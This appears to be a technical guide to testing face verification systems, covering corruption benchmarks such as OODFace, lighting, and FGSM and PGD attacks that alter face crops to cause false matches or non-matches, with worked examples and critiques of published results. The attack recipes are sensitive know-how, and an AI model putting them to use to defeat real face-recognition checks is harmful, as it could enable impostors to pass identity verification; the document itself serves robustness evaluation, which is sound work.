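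Here ρ is the share of light the skin reflects, a is the strength of the ambient light, and d is the strength of a lamp. The vector n is the direction the skin faces at that point, and ℓ is the direction towards the lamp. Where the nose or brow blocks the lamp, the second term drops to zero, leaving a cast shadow.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 on both cheeks, a is 0.2 and d is 0.6. A lamp in front of the face meets both cheeks at the same angle, with n · ℓ = 0.7, so both have a brightness of 126 on the 0–255 scale. If the lamp moves to the left, so that n · ℓ is 0.9 on the left cheek and the right cheek faces away from the lamp, the left cheek rises to 151 and the right falls to 41. Changing the brightness or contrast of the first photograph cannot produce this difference, because those operations apply one function to the whole image, and pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour.

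A global contrast change is also easy to undo. If a system subtracts each image's mean and divides by its standard deviation before passing it to the network, the change disappears, apart from clipping and rounding. Such a system would appear unaffected by lighting in the test but could still fail when a window lights one side of the face.

Captured lighting sets, such as Extended Yale B and CMU Multi-PIE, avoid this problem because they contain photographs of the same people taken as lamps around the head fire one at a time. The shadows and reflections from oily skin are real, and because the pose hardly changes between flashes, the evaluator can attribute most of a drop in score to the light. However, a few hundred volunteers are too few to support claims about very low error rates. If both pictures in a pair come from one session, the person's hair and skin are also the same in both, which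 makes the match unusually easy.

Relighting software estimates the shape of the face and the colour of the skin in an existing photograph, then computes how they would look under a chosen lamp. This lets an evaluator test thousands of people with light from any angle. However, a wrong estimate can change the face as well as the light. A slightly flattened nose could lower the similarity score, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the drop to the shadow. The evaluator can check for this by relighting photographs from a set captured under real lamps and comparing the scores with those of the real photographs under the same lamp. If the scores agree, the software is probably good enough for a larger test.

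### Where the five levels come from

Most corruption tests number their strengths from 1 to 5, a convention that comes from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created that benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation images. They explain the five levels only by noting that corruptions occur at varying intensities. They also ask researchers not to train on the 75 resulting versions, since testing a network on a kind of noise it was trained on reveals little about how networks handle changes they haven't seen.

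*OODFace*, the largest of the face tests described here, uses the same numbers for the six operations above:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise, c | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise, p | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| JPEG quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Brightness, b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
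| Contrast, c | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The numbers suit ImageNet's photographs but may not suit faces. They also depend on image size. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package of the same operations, is designed for images of 224 × 224 pixels. YAMLE applies Gaussian noise of only 0.04 to 0.10 and JPEG quality of 80 to 40 to images of 32 pixels or less, but uses the full-size settings for anything above 64 pixels. A 112-pixel face crop therefore gets the full-size settings, although an 8 × 8 JPEG block covers four times as much of the face as it would in a 224-pixel crop. Results at one size may not hold at another either. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the forerunner of the 2019 paper, found that tests on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

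### What OODFace found

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, December 2024, revised March 2025) tested 19 open models and three commercial services on "out-of-distribution" (OOD) images, which differ in kind from those a model trained on. The benchmark has 20 corruptions, including the six above as well as blur, fog and partly covered faces. It also has ten changes of appearance, such as ageing and make-up. The results below are for corrupted versions of LFW, which has 6,000 pairs.

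For each model, the researchers average accuracy over the five levels of a corruption and then over all corruptions:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{5K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{k,s}$$

Here K is the number of corruptions, and $A_{k,s}$ is the accuracy under corruption k at severity level s. The relative corruption error (RCE) expresses the loss as a share of the clean accuracy, $A_0$:

$$RCE = 1 - \frac{\bar{A}}{A_0}$$

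AdaFace, a 2022 model, had the highest accuracy of the 19 models on clean pairs, at 99.83%. Its accuracy averaged 99.48% over the five levels of JPEG compression and 87.68% over the five levels of Gaussian noise, giving relative errors of 0.35% and 12.2%.

JPEG compression tripled the number of errors, from about 10 wrong pairs in 6,000 to about 31. The relative error is still small because it divides by accuracy, which is close to 100% for every good system. Even if AdaFace did no better than guessing, its relative error would be only about 50%, because half the pairs are genuine and a system that guesses gets 50% right.

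AdaFace's summary figures don't match its separately reported results for each level. The five Gaussian noise results average 92.92%, but the summary gives 87.68%. For JPEG, the average is 99.61% and the summary figure is 99.48%. The two sets of Gaussian noise figures agree for the seven other models in the same group, so the error seems to be in AdaFace's summary column. Noise hurts much more than JPEG in both sets of figures, but the results by level are safer for comparing AdaFace with a close rival.

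Those results also show how much an average can conceal. The table gives accuracy under Gaussian noise for AdaFace and two other models, ArcFace and TopoFR:

| | AdaFace | ArcFace | TopoFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.83% | 99.50% | 99.78% |
| Level 1 (σ = 0.08) | 99.70% | 98.93% | 99.37% |
| Level 2 (σ = 0.12) | 99.57% | 98.42% | 96.72% |
| Level 3 (σ = 0.18) | 98.02% | 96.47% | 86.52% |
| Level 4 (σ = 0.26) | 91.68% | 91.02% | 69.85% |
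| Level 5 (σ = 0.38) | 75.65% | 81.22% | 58.47% |

TopoFR is almost as accurate as AdaFace on clean images but more than 11 points behind at level 3. ArcFace is the least accurate of the three on clean images and the most accurate at the highest noise level. Which model is most robust therefore depends on how much noise the evaluator expects. Across all 19 models, clean accuracy ranged only from 98.20% to 99.83%, while average accuracy under Gaussian noise ranged from 73% to 93%. Kang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness to corruption.

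Accuracy fell suddenly as contrast decreased. At a contrast factor of 0.4, every model stayed above 97%. At 0.05, AdaFace still decided 98.37% of the pairs correctly, but 14 of the 19 models fell below 60%, close to guessing. *COD10K-C* (2026), a robustness test for software that finds camouflaged objects, found only small losses under brightness and contrast changes, and explains them by noting that such changes leave spatial structure intact. That explanation can't be complete, because the structure of the face is also nearly intact at 0.05, yet most models failed. They probably failed because the input values were so far from those in training.

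Which corruptions do the most harm also depends on the task. In *COD10K-C*, one detection model's score fell from 0.734 to 0.636 under JPEG compression, a loss of 13%, and to 0.566 under Gaussian noise. Most of the face models lost less than 2% under JPEG. Detecting a camouflaged object requires finding its exact outline, which JPEG blocks make jagged, whereas a face matcher can probably rely on coarser features.

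Training one network to resist PGD attacks lowered its average accuracy over the 20 corruptions in *OODFace* from 91.17% to 78.60%, partly because its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.53% to 90.85%. GFPGAN, a program that restores damaged face images, raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by an average of 8.9 points but lowered AdaFace's overall average by two points. Kang and colleagues suspect that it distorted facial features. An evaluator should therefore state whether the system restores images before comparing them.

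*Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, accepted for publication in June 2025, also reports that sensor noise, lighting shifts and motion blur severely reduce accuracy. It introduces a benchmark of older Korean faces because existing collections contain too few elderly East Asian people.

### Corrupted crops and refused images

Kang and colleagues ran the detector MTCNN on the clean photographs, aligned the faces, and only then added the corruption, so the open models received perfectly placed crops at every level of noise. In a real system, the detector has to find the eyes and nose in the noisy picture first, and if it misplaces them, the network gets a crooked crop. The open-model results therefore measure only the embedding network's robustness, and complete systems could do considerably worse. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* includes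 the landmark step in its test, so its results combine the effects of the degraded image, the landmark errors and the classifier.

Corrupting the crop can also make a test too hard. Suppose a face is 448 pixels wide in the original photograph and the software shrinks it to 112 by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Averaging 16 independent values cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ = 0.38 in the photograph becomes about 0.095 in the crop, between levels 1 and 2. The detector, which works on the photograph, may receive a much noisier image than the embedding network. To test the whole system, an evaluator should therefore corrupt the photograph before the software detects and crops the face.

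Results also depend on which photographs the evaluator alters. The researchers corrupted all of LFW, so both images in a pair appear to have had the same treatment. At a border gate, the passport photograph would be clean and only the new picture would be noisy. The effect of corrupting the second image too is hard to predict, because it removes more information about identity but may also make the two images more alike.

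The commercial services' own detectors rejected many of the corrupted images. Averaged over the five levels of Gaussian noise, Aliyun rejected 90% of the images, iFLYTEK 72% and Tencent 49%. None of the three rejected any clean images, so the cropping alone can't explain the failures. *OODFace* describes the noise as light in its introduction, but the figure it gives there for Tencent matches the average over all five levels, which include σ = 0.38, far from light noise. Under JPEG compression, each service rejected fewer than 1% of the images.

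For these services the researchers report "actual accuracy", the share of all samples that a service both accepted and decided correctly:

$$\text{actual accuracy} = (1 - r) \times \text{accuracy on accepted samples}$$

This formula counts every refusal as an error, which is reasonable for genuine pairs but not for impostor pairs, where a refusal causes no false match. A service that refused every pair would score 0%, while one that tossed a coin for each pair would score 50% and admit half the impostors.

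In the last column below, refused impostor pairs count as correct decisions. The figures are estimates because they rely on the assumption that each service refused genuine and impostor pairs equally often.

| Gaussian noise | Rejection rate | Accuracy on accepted samples | "Actual accuracy" | With refused impostors counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% | 54.9% |
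| iFLYTEK | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% | 61.8% |
| Tencent | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% | 73.5% |

The order stays the same. Aliyun's service would still be almost useless on such images, but it is inconvenient rather than dangerous, because the answers it did give were usually right. A better report would give the false reject rate and the false accept rate separately.

The accuracy on accepted samples is probably also slightly inflated, because Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset instead of fixing one beforehand.

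### A doubtful noise level

Salt-and-pepper noise, one of the 20 corruptions, turns whole pixels black or white. Its printed levels, from 0.01% of pixels at level 1 to 0.5% at level 5, are hard to believe. Level 1 would alter about one of the 12,544 pixels in a 112 × 112 crop, yet SphereFace, an older model, fell from 98.20% on clean images to 76.97% at that level. The same model scored 91.30% under level 1 impulse noise, which alters 3% of the colour values, or more than 1,100 in a crop of that size.

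The most likely explanation is that the printed numbers are too small. If they are fractions mistaken for percentages, the real range is 1% to 50%. Even that doesn't quite fit, because changing 1% of pixels is still a smaller change than level 1 of impulse noise, yet the loss was larger. Anyone who wants to reuse these levels should first check the code that produced the images, which is the only way to settle the question. Until then, the salt-and-pepper results show that some amount of this noise is very harmful, but not how much.

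### Choosing levels for a particular use

Different operations at the same level number can cause very different losses. At level 3, AdaFace lost 1.8 points under Gaussian noise and 0.1 under JPEG compression. This shows only that JPEG quality 15 harmed this model less than noise of σ = 0.18, not that compression is harmless. To compare the operations fairly, an evaluator needs to know how often each strength occurs where the system will be used.

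The evaluator can measure a camera's noise directly by taking two pictures of the same still scene with the same settings. The pictures differ mainly by their noise, so the standard deviation of their difference, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, estimates σ for one picture. Repeating this at several times of day gives a range of σ, which the evaluator can use to set test levels for a typical picture, a bad one and the worst in a thousand. If the camera's noise forms blotches, adding patches of recorded noise to the test images will be more realistic than adding Gaussian noise.

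The upload software usually has a known compression quality setting. The standard test levels are harsh. Even level 1 is quality 25, while the default in Pillow, the image library that the ImageNet-C code uses, is 75. A service that receives ordinary phone uploads might test qualities of 90, 75, 50, 30 and 15. Heavy compression is relevant where storage is tiny. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), for example, addresses face images smaller than a kilobyte. NIST published a report on face recognition with compressed images in 2011, before today's networks existed.

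For lighting, the evaluator can note where the lamps and windows are and photograph a few dozen volunteers at the site at different hours. This sample is too small to measure a low error rate, but large enough to see which lighting angles lower the scores and to check whether relit images show the same drops.

Including at least one severity level beyond anything expected helps to find where the system fails. How far to go is a matter of judgement. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies how image models represent concepts, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible. Such images are still useful in a face test, because the system should refuse an unrecognisable face. The evaluator should report those levels separately and look mainly at rejections and false matches, since a false non-match on a face that no human could recognise is a minor fault.

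Noise tests need repeated runs because each new random seed gives a different noise pattern, and several runs show how much the result depends on chance. JPEG compression and changes to brightness or contrast produce the same image every time, so they don't need repeated runs. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* rightly doesn't count its fixed settings as independent repetitions.

### What an average leaves out

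An average over corruptions depends on which ones the benchmark includes. Five of the 20 in *OODFace* are kinds of noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse, salt-and-pepper, and speckle noise, which grows in proportion to brightness. Noise therefore makes up a quarter of the average and JPEG compression a twentieth. Over all 20 corruptions, ArcFace averages 95.2% and TopoFR 92.5%. Without the five kinds of noise, TopoFR leads with 96.1% to ArcFace's 95.8%. The choice between the two models would therefore depend on how many kinds of noise the benchmark includes.

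Averages by category have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues describe the losses from "sensor" corruptions, such as defocus blur, as negligible for most models. But in their results, TopoFR kept 99.7% accuracy when the colours shifted and only 85.5% under defocus blur. The second figure is the relevant one for a user with a smudged lens.

Giving each level the same weight raises a similar problem. Suppose an operator finds that 90% of kiosk pictures are clean, 8% have noise of about level 1 and 2% have noise of about level 3. TopoFR's expected accuracy is then

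$$0.90 \times 99.78\% + 0.08 \times 99.37\% + 0.02 \times 86.52\% = 99.5\%.$$

The system's unweighted average accuracy over the five noise levels is 82.2%, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that it fails on about one pair in six. The weighted average, however, obscures the 13.5% error rate for people in the worst 2% of pictures. If those pictures all come from one badly placed kiosk, the operator should move it.

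## FGSM and PGD applied to pairs of faces

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) calculate how to change each pixel so that the score moves towards a wrong decision, whereas noise and bad light alter a picture without regard to the score. Both methods come from research on image classifiers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of how PGD proceeds from step to step, traces FGSM to a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues and PGD to later work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The original attacks raise a classifier's loss, which measures how badly it has labelled an image. A verification system doesn't label faces, so the evaluator needs a different loss.

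### The score as the loss

Let x be the aligned crop of the first photograph, f the embedding network and $e_b$ the embedding of the second photograph, which stays unaltered. The score s(x) is the cosine similarity of f(x) and $e_b$. The simplest attack loss is the score itself, with a sign that depends on the kind of pair:

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} -s(x) & \text{for a genuine pair} \\ +s(x) & \text{for an impostor pair} \end{cases}$$

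The attack always raises L. This lowers the score of a genuine pair, towards a false non-match, and raises the score of an impostor pair, towards a false match.

The loss does not include the threshold τ. The evaluator uses τ only to count flipped decisions, so the same attacked crops can be used for several thresholds, provided the code doesn't stop as soon as a decision flips.

To raise L, the attack needs its gradient, which has one number for every colour value in the crop. A crop of 160 × 160 pixels has 76,800 of them. Each number gives the rate at which L changes as that value rises. The software works backwards from the score to the pixels by the chain rule, and the first stage is the effect of the embedding $e_a = f(x)$ on the score:

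$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_a} = \frac{1}{\lVert e_a \rVert}\left(\frac{e_b}{\lVert e_b \rVert} - s\,\frac{e_a}{\lVert e_a \rVert}\right)$$

This vector is at right angles to $e_a$, and moving $e_a$ along it turns $e_a$ towards $e_b$. It shrinks to zero as s approaches 1. If a photograph has been paired with itself by mistake, the gradient contains only rounding errors and gives the attack no useful direction.

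Some programs scale the two embeddings to length 1 and use the distance between them instead of their cosine, s. The squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so its gradient has the opposite signs to the gradient of s. Increasing the distance therefore produces the same attack as decreasing s.

### One step: FGSM

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

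Here $g_i$ is the gradient for colour value i, and the budget requires every $\delta_i$ to lie between −ε and ε. Each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ is ε in the direction of $g_i$. The best change under this approximation therefore moves every value by the full ε, whether its gradient is large or tiny:

$$x_{adv} = \text{clip}\left(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L),\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

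Clipping keeps the result within the valid pixel range, which is −1 to 1 in Mahmoudifar's pipeline and 0 to 1 in many others.

An invented crop of three colour values, (0.200, −0.500, 0.995), is small enough to attack by hand. Its embedding is (3, 4) and the other photograph's is (1, 0), so the score is 3/5, or 0.600. The pair is genuine, and the system accepts it because the score is above the threshold of 0.58. The formula above gives (0.128, −0.096) as the gradient of the score with respect to the crop's embedding.

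In this toy network, raising the first colour value by a small amount h changes the embedding by (10h, −5h). Raising the second changes it by (−5h, 5h), and raising the third changes it by (5h, 10h). The gradient of the score for the first value is 10 × 0.128 + (−5) × (−0.096) = 1.76. The gradients for the second and third values are −1.12 and −0.32. An attack on a genuine pair is meant to lower the score, so it moves each value in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, lowering the first value and raising the other two.

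With ε = 0.010 the crop becomes (0.190, −0.490, 1.005), and the clip cuts the last value to 1.000. The linear estimate of the fall in score is

$$1.76 \times 0.010 + 1.12 \times 0.010 + 0.32 \times 0.005 = 0.0304.$$

The new embedding is (2.875, 4.150), and its exact score is 0.569. The system now rejects the pair.

### Many steps: PGD

FGSM relies on a gradient measured at the clean crop. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and a direction that lowered the score at the start may raise it halfway through. PGD therefore takes a smaller step α, measures the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

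$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(\Pi_\varepsilon\left[x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t)\right)\right],\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted one:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon[z]_i = \min\left(\max(z_i,\ x_i - \varepsilon),\ x_i + \varepsilon\right)$$

With α = 0.004, if the gradient keeps the same sign, the first colour value of the toy crop would go from 0.200 to 0.196, 0.192 and then 0.188. The last value is 0.012 from the original, which exceeds the limit of 0.010, so the projection moves it back to 0.190.

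The budget ε is an assumption about the attacker, and the evaluator has to justify it. The other settings only determine how well the search uses that budget, so the evaluator should choose them to make the attack as strong as possible.

If the step size α is too large, pixel values jump back and forth between the two edges of the budget. If α is too small for the number of steps T, they can't reach the intended edge. A value that starts at the wrong edge has to move 2ε to reach the other, so T × α should be at least 2ε and preferably several times that. Durgule uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, for a total of 5ε.

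A random start moves every colour value by a random amount between −ε and ε before the first step. This helps when the gradient at the clean crop is uninformative or leads the search to a point where it gets stuck. A restart repeats the whole search from a new random point, and a pair counts as flipped if any run flips it. Durgule uses three restarts to measure accuracy under attack.

### A master's thesis that used both attacks

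Mahmoudifar's master's thesis (June 2026) applies FGSM and PGD to InceptionResnetV1, a publicly available embedding network, without retraining it. At the equal-error threshold from the validation set, about 0.227, the system has an FMR and an FNMR of 8.3% each on clean test pairs, so it wrongly accepts one impostor in 12. Setting the threshold for an FMR of 1% would raise the FNMR to 17.9%.

The network's training data and the thesis's photographs both come from VGGFace2, which reserves 500 people for testing. The 500 people in the thesis may be the same ones, but Mahmoudifar doesn't confirm this. If the network had trained on the people in the thesis, we would expect unusually well-separated scores, and the 8.3% error rate doesn't suggest this.

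For the attacks, Mahmoudifar chose 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs that the clean system decides correctly, and altered only the first crop in each pair. The table gives the share of decisions that each attack flipped. The second column converts ε to grey levels, the 255 equal steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

| ε | Grey levels | FGSM, genuine | FGSM, impostor | PGD, genuine | PGD, impostor |
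|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.26 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.004 | 0.51 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.006 | 0.77 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.008 | 1.02 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.010 | 1.28 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

At ε = 0.010, FGSM flipped 55.75% of the 400 decisions and PGD flipped 66%. PGD at ε = 0.008 flipped almost exactly as many as FGSM at 0.010, so recalculating the gradient reduced the ε needed by about a fifth.

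The results are less clear at the smallest budget, ε = 0.002, where FGSM flipped 34 pairs and PGD flipped 38. Even if PGD flipped the same 34 pairs and four more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125, so these counts don't show that PGD was stronger.

The gap between genuine and impostor pairs at ε = 0.010 is too wide to be chance. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% intervals are 43% to 56% for genuine pairs and 77% to 87% for impostor pairs. The true intervals are wider because the test set has only 76 people, who each appear in about eight pairs on average, but they probably still don't overlap.

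Including the pairs that the system already got wrong gives an FNMR of about 54% and an FMR of about 84% for PGD at ε = 0.010, if the 400 pairs are typical of those the system got right.

### Budgets smaller than a grey level

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the pixel scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, one grey level is 2/255, or about 0.0078, so ε = 0.010 is about 1.3 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 2.6 levels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing models by attacking them, uses 8 levels as an example for photographs. Mahmoudifar's largest budget is less than a sixth of that, which makes the high success rates more striking.

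However, an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. If the clean crop holds whole levels, a change of 0.26 levels rounds back to the original, so saving the image erases the attack at ε = 0.002. An attacker could then produce the 34 and 38 flipped decisions only by passing unrounded values straight to the network.

The larger budgets of ε = 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010 correspond to changes of 0.51, 0.77, 1.02 and 1.28 levels, which all round to one level. FGSM takes its signs from the same clean crop each time, so after rounding, all four attacks would produce the same image. FGSM's overall success rate rises from 21.75% at ε = 0.004 to 55.75% at ε = 0.010, but none of that rise could occur in images saved with 8 bits per colour value. At ε = 0.004, the rounded change would also be about twice the stated budget.

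If the software instead resized the face in floating-point arithmetic and never rounded the crop, a shift of 0.26 levels would move about a quarter of the values to the next whole level. These values would all move in the chosen direction, so much of the attack would probably survive.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by stating ε in whole grey levels, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and rounding each attacked crop before computing its final score. If the clean crop has fractional pixel values, it also needs rounding before the attack, so that the baseline and the attacked image are comparable.

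### Seven steps that barely reach the edge

Mahmoudifar's PGD takes seven steps of ε/7, and the description includes no random start. A colour value can therefore change by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at all seven steps. If the sign is opposite at one step, the total change is 5/7 of ε, and if it is opposite at two, the change is 3/7 of ε. The projection has no effect, because the seven steps can't move a value further than ε.

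If each sign agreed with the eventual direction 90% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than half of the values would reach the edge, and the average change would be 80% of ε. Real gradient signs aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. The attack also has few steps in which to recover from a bad start, since a value that moves the wrong way for three steps needs three more to return to its starting point.

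Carlini and colleagues describe the Basic Iterative Method, an older attack, as nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start. Mahmoudifar's attack is closer to that method than to Durgule's version of PGD.

A stronger search would probably flip more decisions, so 66% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve against these 400 pairs at that budget. We can still conclude that the system is vulnerable, because even this weak attack succeeded. The measured advantage of PGD over FGSM is less reliable and is probably too small. Surviving this attack would have been little evidence that a system was robust.

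### Why impostor pairs were easier to flip

Mahmoudifar suggests that genuine pairs resisted better because their scores were further from the threshold. In the thesis, the 400 clean pairs had an average genuine score of 0.607 and an average impostor score of −0.009. To reach the threshold of 0.227, the average genuine score had to fall by 0.381, while the average impostor score had to rise by only 0.236.

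We can use the budget at which half of the pairs flipped to estimate how fast the attack moved the scores, because a typical pair has just reached the threshold at that budget. For PGD on genuine pairs, this happened at an ε of about 0.010. The typical score had then moved by 0.381, or 0.038 for each 0.001 of budget. For impostor pairs, interpolating between the results at 0.004 and 0.006 gives an ε of about 0.0055 and a movement of 0.043 for each 0.001.

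The two rates are similar, so most of the gap seems to come from the position of the threshold. This estimate assumes that the average pair is typical and that the score changes in proportion to ε. The small remaining difference could arise because each further increase in ε changes the score less. That would lower the rate more for genuine pairs, whose scores have to move further to reach the threshold.

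If this is right, the finding that impostor pairs are easier to attack depends on the equal-error threshold. A threshold of about 0.30, halfway between the two averages, should make the two kinds of pair about equally easy to flip. At a strict threshold, such as a border gate might use, genuine pairs would probably be easier to flip. Anyone with the stored scores could test this without running another attack, by recounting the flipped decisions at other thresholds. But a fair count would require attacks on the full list of pairs, because the threshold determines which pairs are correctly decided before the attack.

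A second test would compare pairs that start equally far from the threshold, for example genuine pairs 0.2 above it and impostor pairs 0.2 below it. If the attack still flipped more of the impostor pairs, the network's similarity scores would be easier to raise than to lower.

### Checks on an attack that fails

An attack can fail because the system is robust or because the attack is faulty. To tell which, evaluators usually start with the checks that Carlini and colleagues collected in 2019. Carlini's team warns against using FGSM as the only attack, because Goodfellow's team proposed it to show that neural networks are nearly linear, not as a strong test.

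Some checks need only the table of results. PGD should succeed more often than FGSM, since it can search the same budget more thoroughly, and the success rate should rise with ε, since a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Mahmoudifar's results pass both checks at every budget.

Other checks need further runs. The evaluator can double the number of steps and see whether more decisions flip. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks on photographs with a budget of 8 levels generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and they know of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They recommend trying random starts at least once, and cite earlier work in which ten or more starting points were effective.

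The extra computing is modest for a test of this size. With 400 pairs, 100 steps and ten restarts, PGD needs 400,000 gradients for each budget, compared with 2,800 for the seven-step attack. A graphics card that handles 500 crops a second would compute the 400,000 gradients in about 13 minutes.

Plotting the score at each step shows how the search progressed. For a genuine pair, the curve should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If it zigzags, a smaller step size may help. A curve that is flat from the start suggests that something is blocking the gradient, such as a rounding operation between the crop and the network.

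A very large budget guarantees that a successful attack exists. With ε = 1 on the −1 to 1 scale, an attack can turn any crop plain grey, so no system could separate genuine pairs from impostors. With ε = 2 it can turn the crop into any image, including a copy of the other photograph, which would score 1. If an attack on impostor pairs fails even with this budget, its code or search has a fault. Mahmoudifar's budgets stop at 1.3 grey levels, which is too small to test whether the success rate would reach 100%.

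Random noise of the same size gives a lower reference point. Under the rough assumptions of the first section, a chosen pattern on a crop of 76,800 values moves the score about 277 times as far as a typical random one. If PGD shifts a score by 0.38, noise that moves every value up or down by the same ε would shift it by only about 0.001. Noise should therefore flip only pairs already very close to the threshold. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying 10,000 or more noise patterns for each image. If any of them flips a pair that PGD could not, PGD has missed an error.

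Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators who run several attacks to report results image by image. For faces, a pair counts as broken if any attack flips it. In the thesis, FGSM flipped 223 pairs at ε = 0.010 and PGD flipped 264. The combined count could be higher than 264, because FGSM may have flipped some pairs that PGD did not.

### From a checklist to automatic tests

Advice alone did not solve the problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point out that researchers later found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after the checklist. Two of the flawed evaluations that they cite used PGD with only seven and ten steps. They turned the advice into six indicators that software can compute:

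1. The gradient is zero, or the software can't calculate it.
2. The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the image, so the gradient is a poor guide.
3. The attack found a successful image along the way but returned a later, unsuccessful one.
4. The best loss was still improving by 1% or more of its total range over the last ten steps.
5. The attack fools the simplified model that it used for its gradients but not the complete system.
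6. The attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The third fault affected the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries at the time. For face pairs, the fix is to store the lowest-scoring crop so far for a genuine pair, or the highest-scoring for an impostor pair, and return it.

The second indicator needs adapting because it divides the change in loss by the loss at the starting point. An impostor pair can easily have a score near zero. If the score is −0.009, a harmless change of 0.001 is an 11% change, and the software would raise a false alarm. An absolute limit on the change in score would be more suitable.

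Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six tests doesn't rule out a stronger attack. Durgule's experiments on small classifiers of clothing images show one reason for caution. He recorded attacks on 3,000 correctly classified examples for each model. Models trained against attacks had similar average loss curves, although their accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the models better. A smooth curve that levels off is therefore evidence that the search has finished, but the evaluator still has to count the flipped decisions to measure robustness. In a face test, the evaluator can also easily record the first step at which each score crosses the threshold.

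An attack's strength can also depend on the software library used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and found that Auto-PGD was optimal or close to it in its authors' code and in the AdvLib library, but much weaker in the ART library. An evaluator who names only the attack therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge its strength.

### Adapting AutoAttack to pairs

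AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs little tuning. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks and notes that any single attack often measures robustness inaccurately. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) lists the four as Auto-PGD with two different losses, Fast Adaptive Boundary and Square. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. Fast Adaptive Boundary searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square tries random square patches and uses no gradients, so it is a black-box attack.

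All four are designed for a classifier that takes one image and returns a score for each class, whereas a verification system takes two images and returns one number. The classifier used to train the embedding network is a poor substitute target because its classes are the people in the training set. The people in the test are normally not among them, so there is no correct label to attack, and changing the predicted class need not move the similarity to a particular passport photograph across the threshold.

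The evaluator could instead wrap the system as a classifier with two classes, "match" and "non-match". Auto-PGD's first loss, cross-entropy, then works, but adds nothing. For a genuine pair it becomes

$$L_{CE} = \log\left(1 + e^{-k(s - \tau)}\right),$$

where k is a scaling factor. This loss rises whenever s falls, so its gradient has the same signs as that of −s and leads to the same steps. It can also be worse in practice. With k = 64, a scale that some training methods for face recognition use, and a score 0.38 above the threshold, the probability of "match" is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero and the attack never starts. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors* discusses such floating-point errors as a cause of overestimated robustness. Using the score itself as the loss avoids this one.

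Auto-PGD's second loss, the difference of logits ratio, can't handle two classes at all. A logit is a classifier's raw score for one class. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ are the three highest, the loss is

$$L_{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss can't be computed with only two classes because its denominator requires a third logit. The denominator prevents rescaled outputs from masking a model's gradients. A face test has little need for this protection because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1.

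A version for pairs can keep the variety of methods. Auto-PGD can raise the pair loss L directly, with random restarts. Square can use the score in place of the class scores. For Fast Adaptive Boundary, the boundary is the set of crops that score exactly τ, and a linear estimate of the budget needed to reach it is

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{|s - \tau|}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

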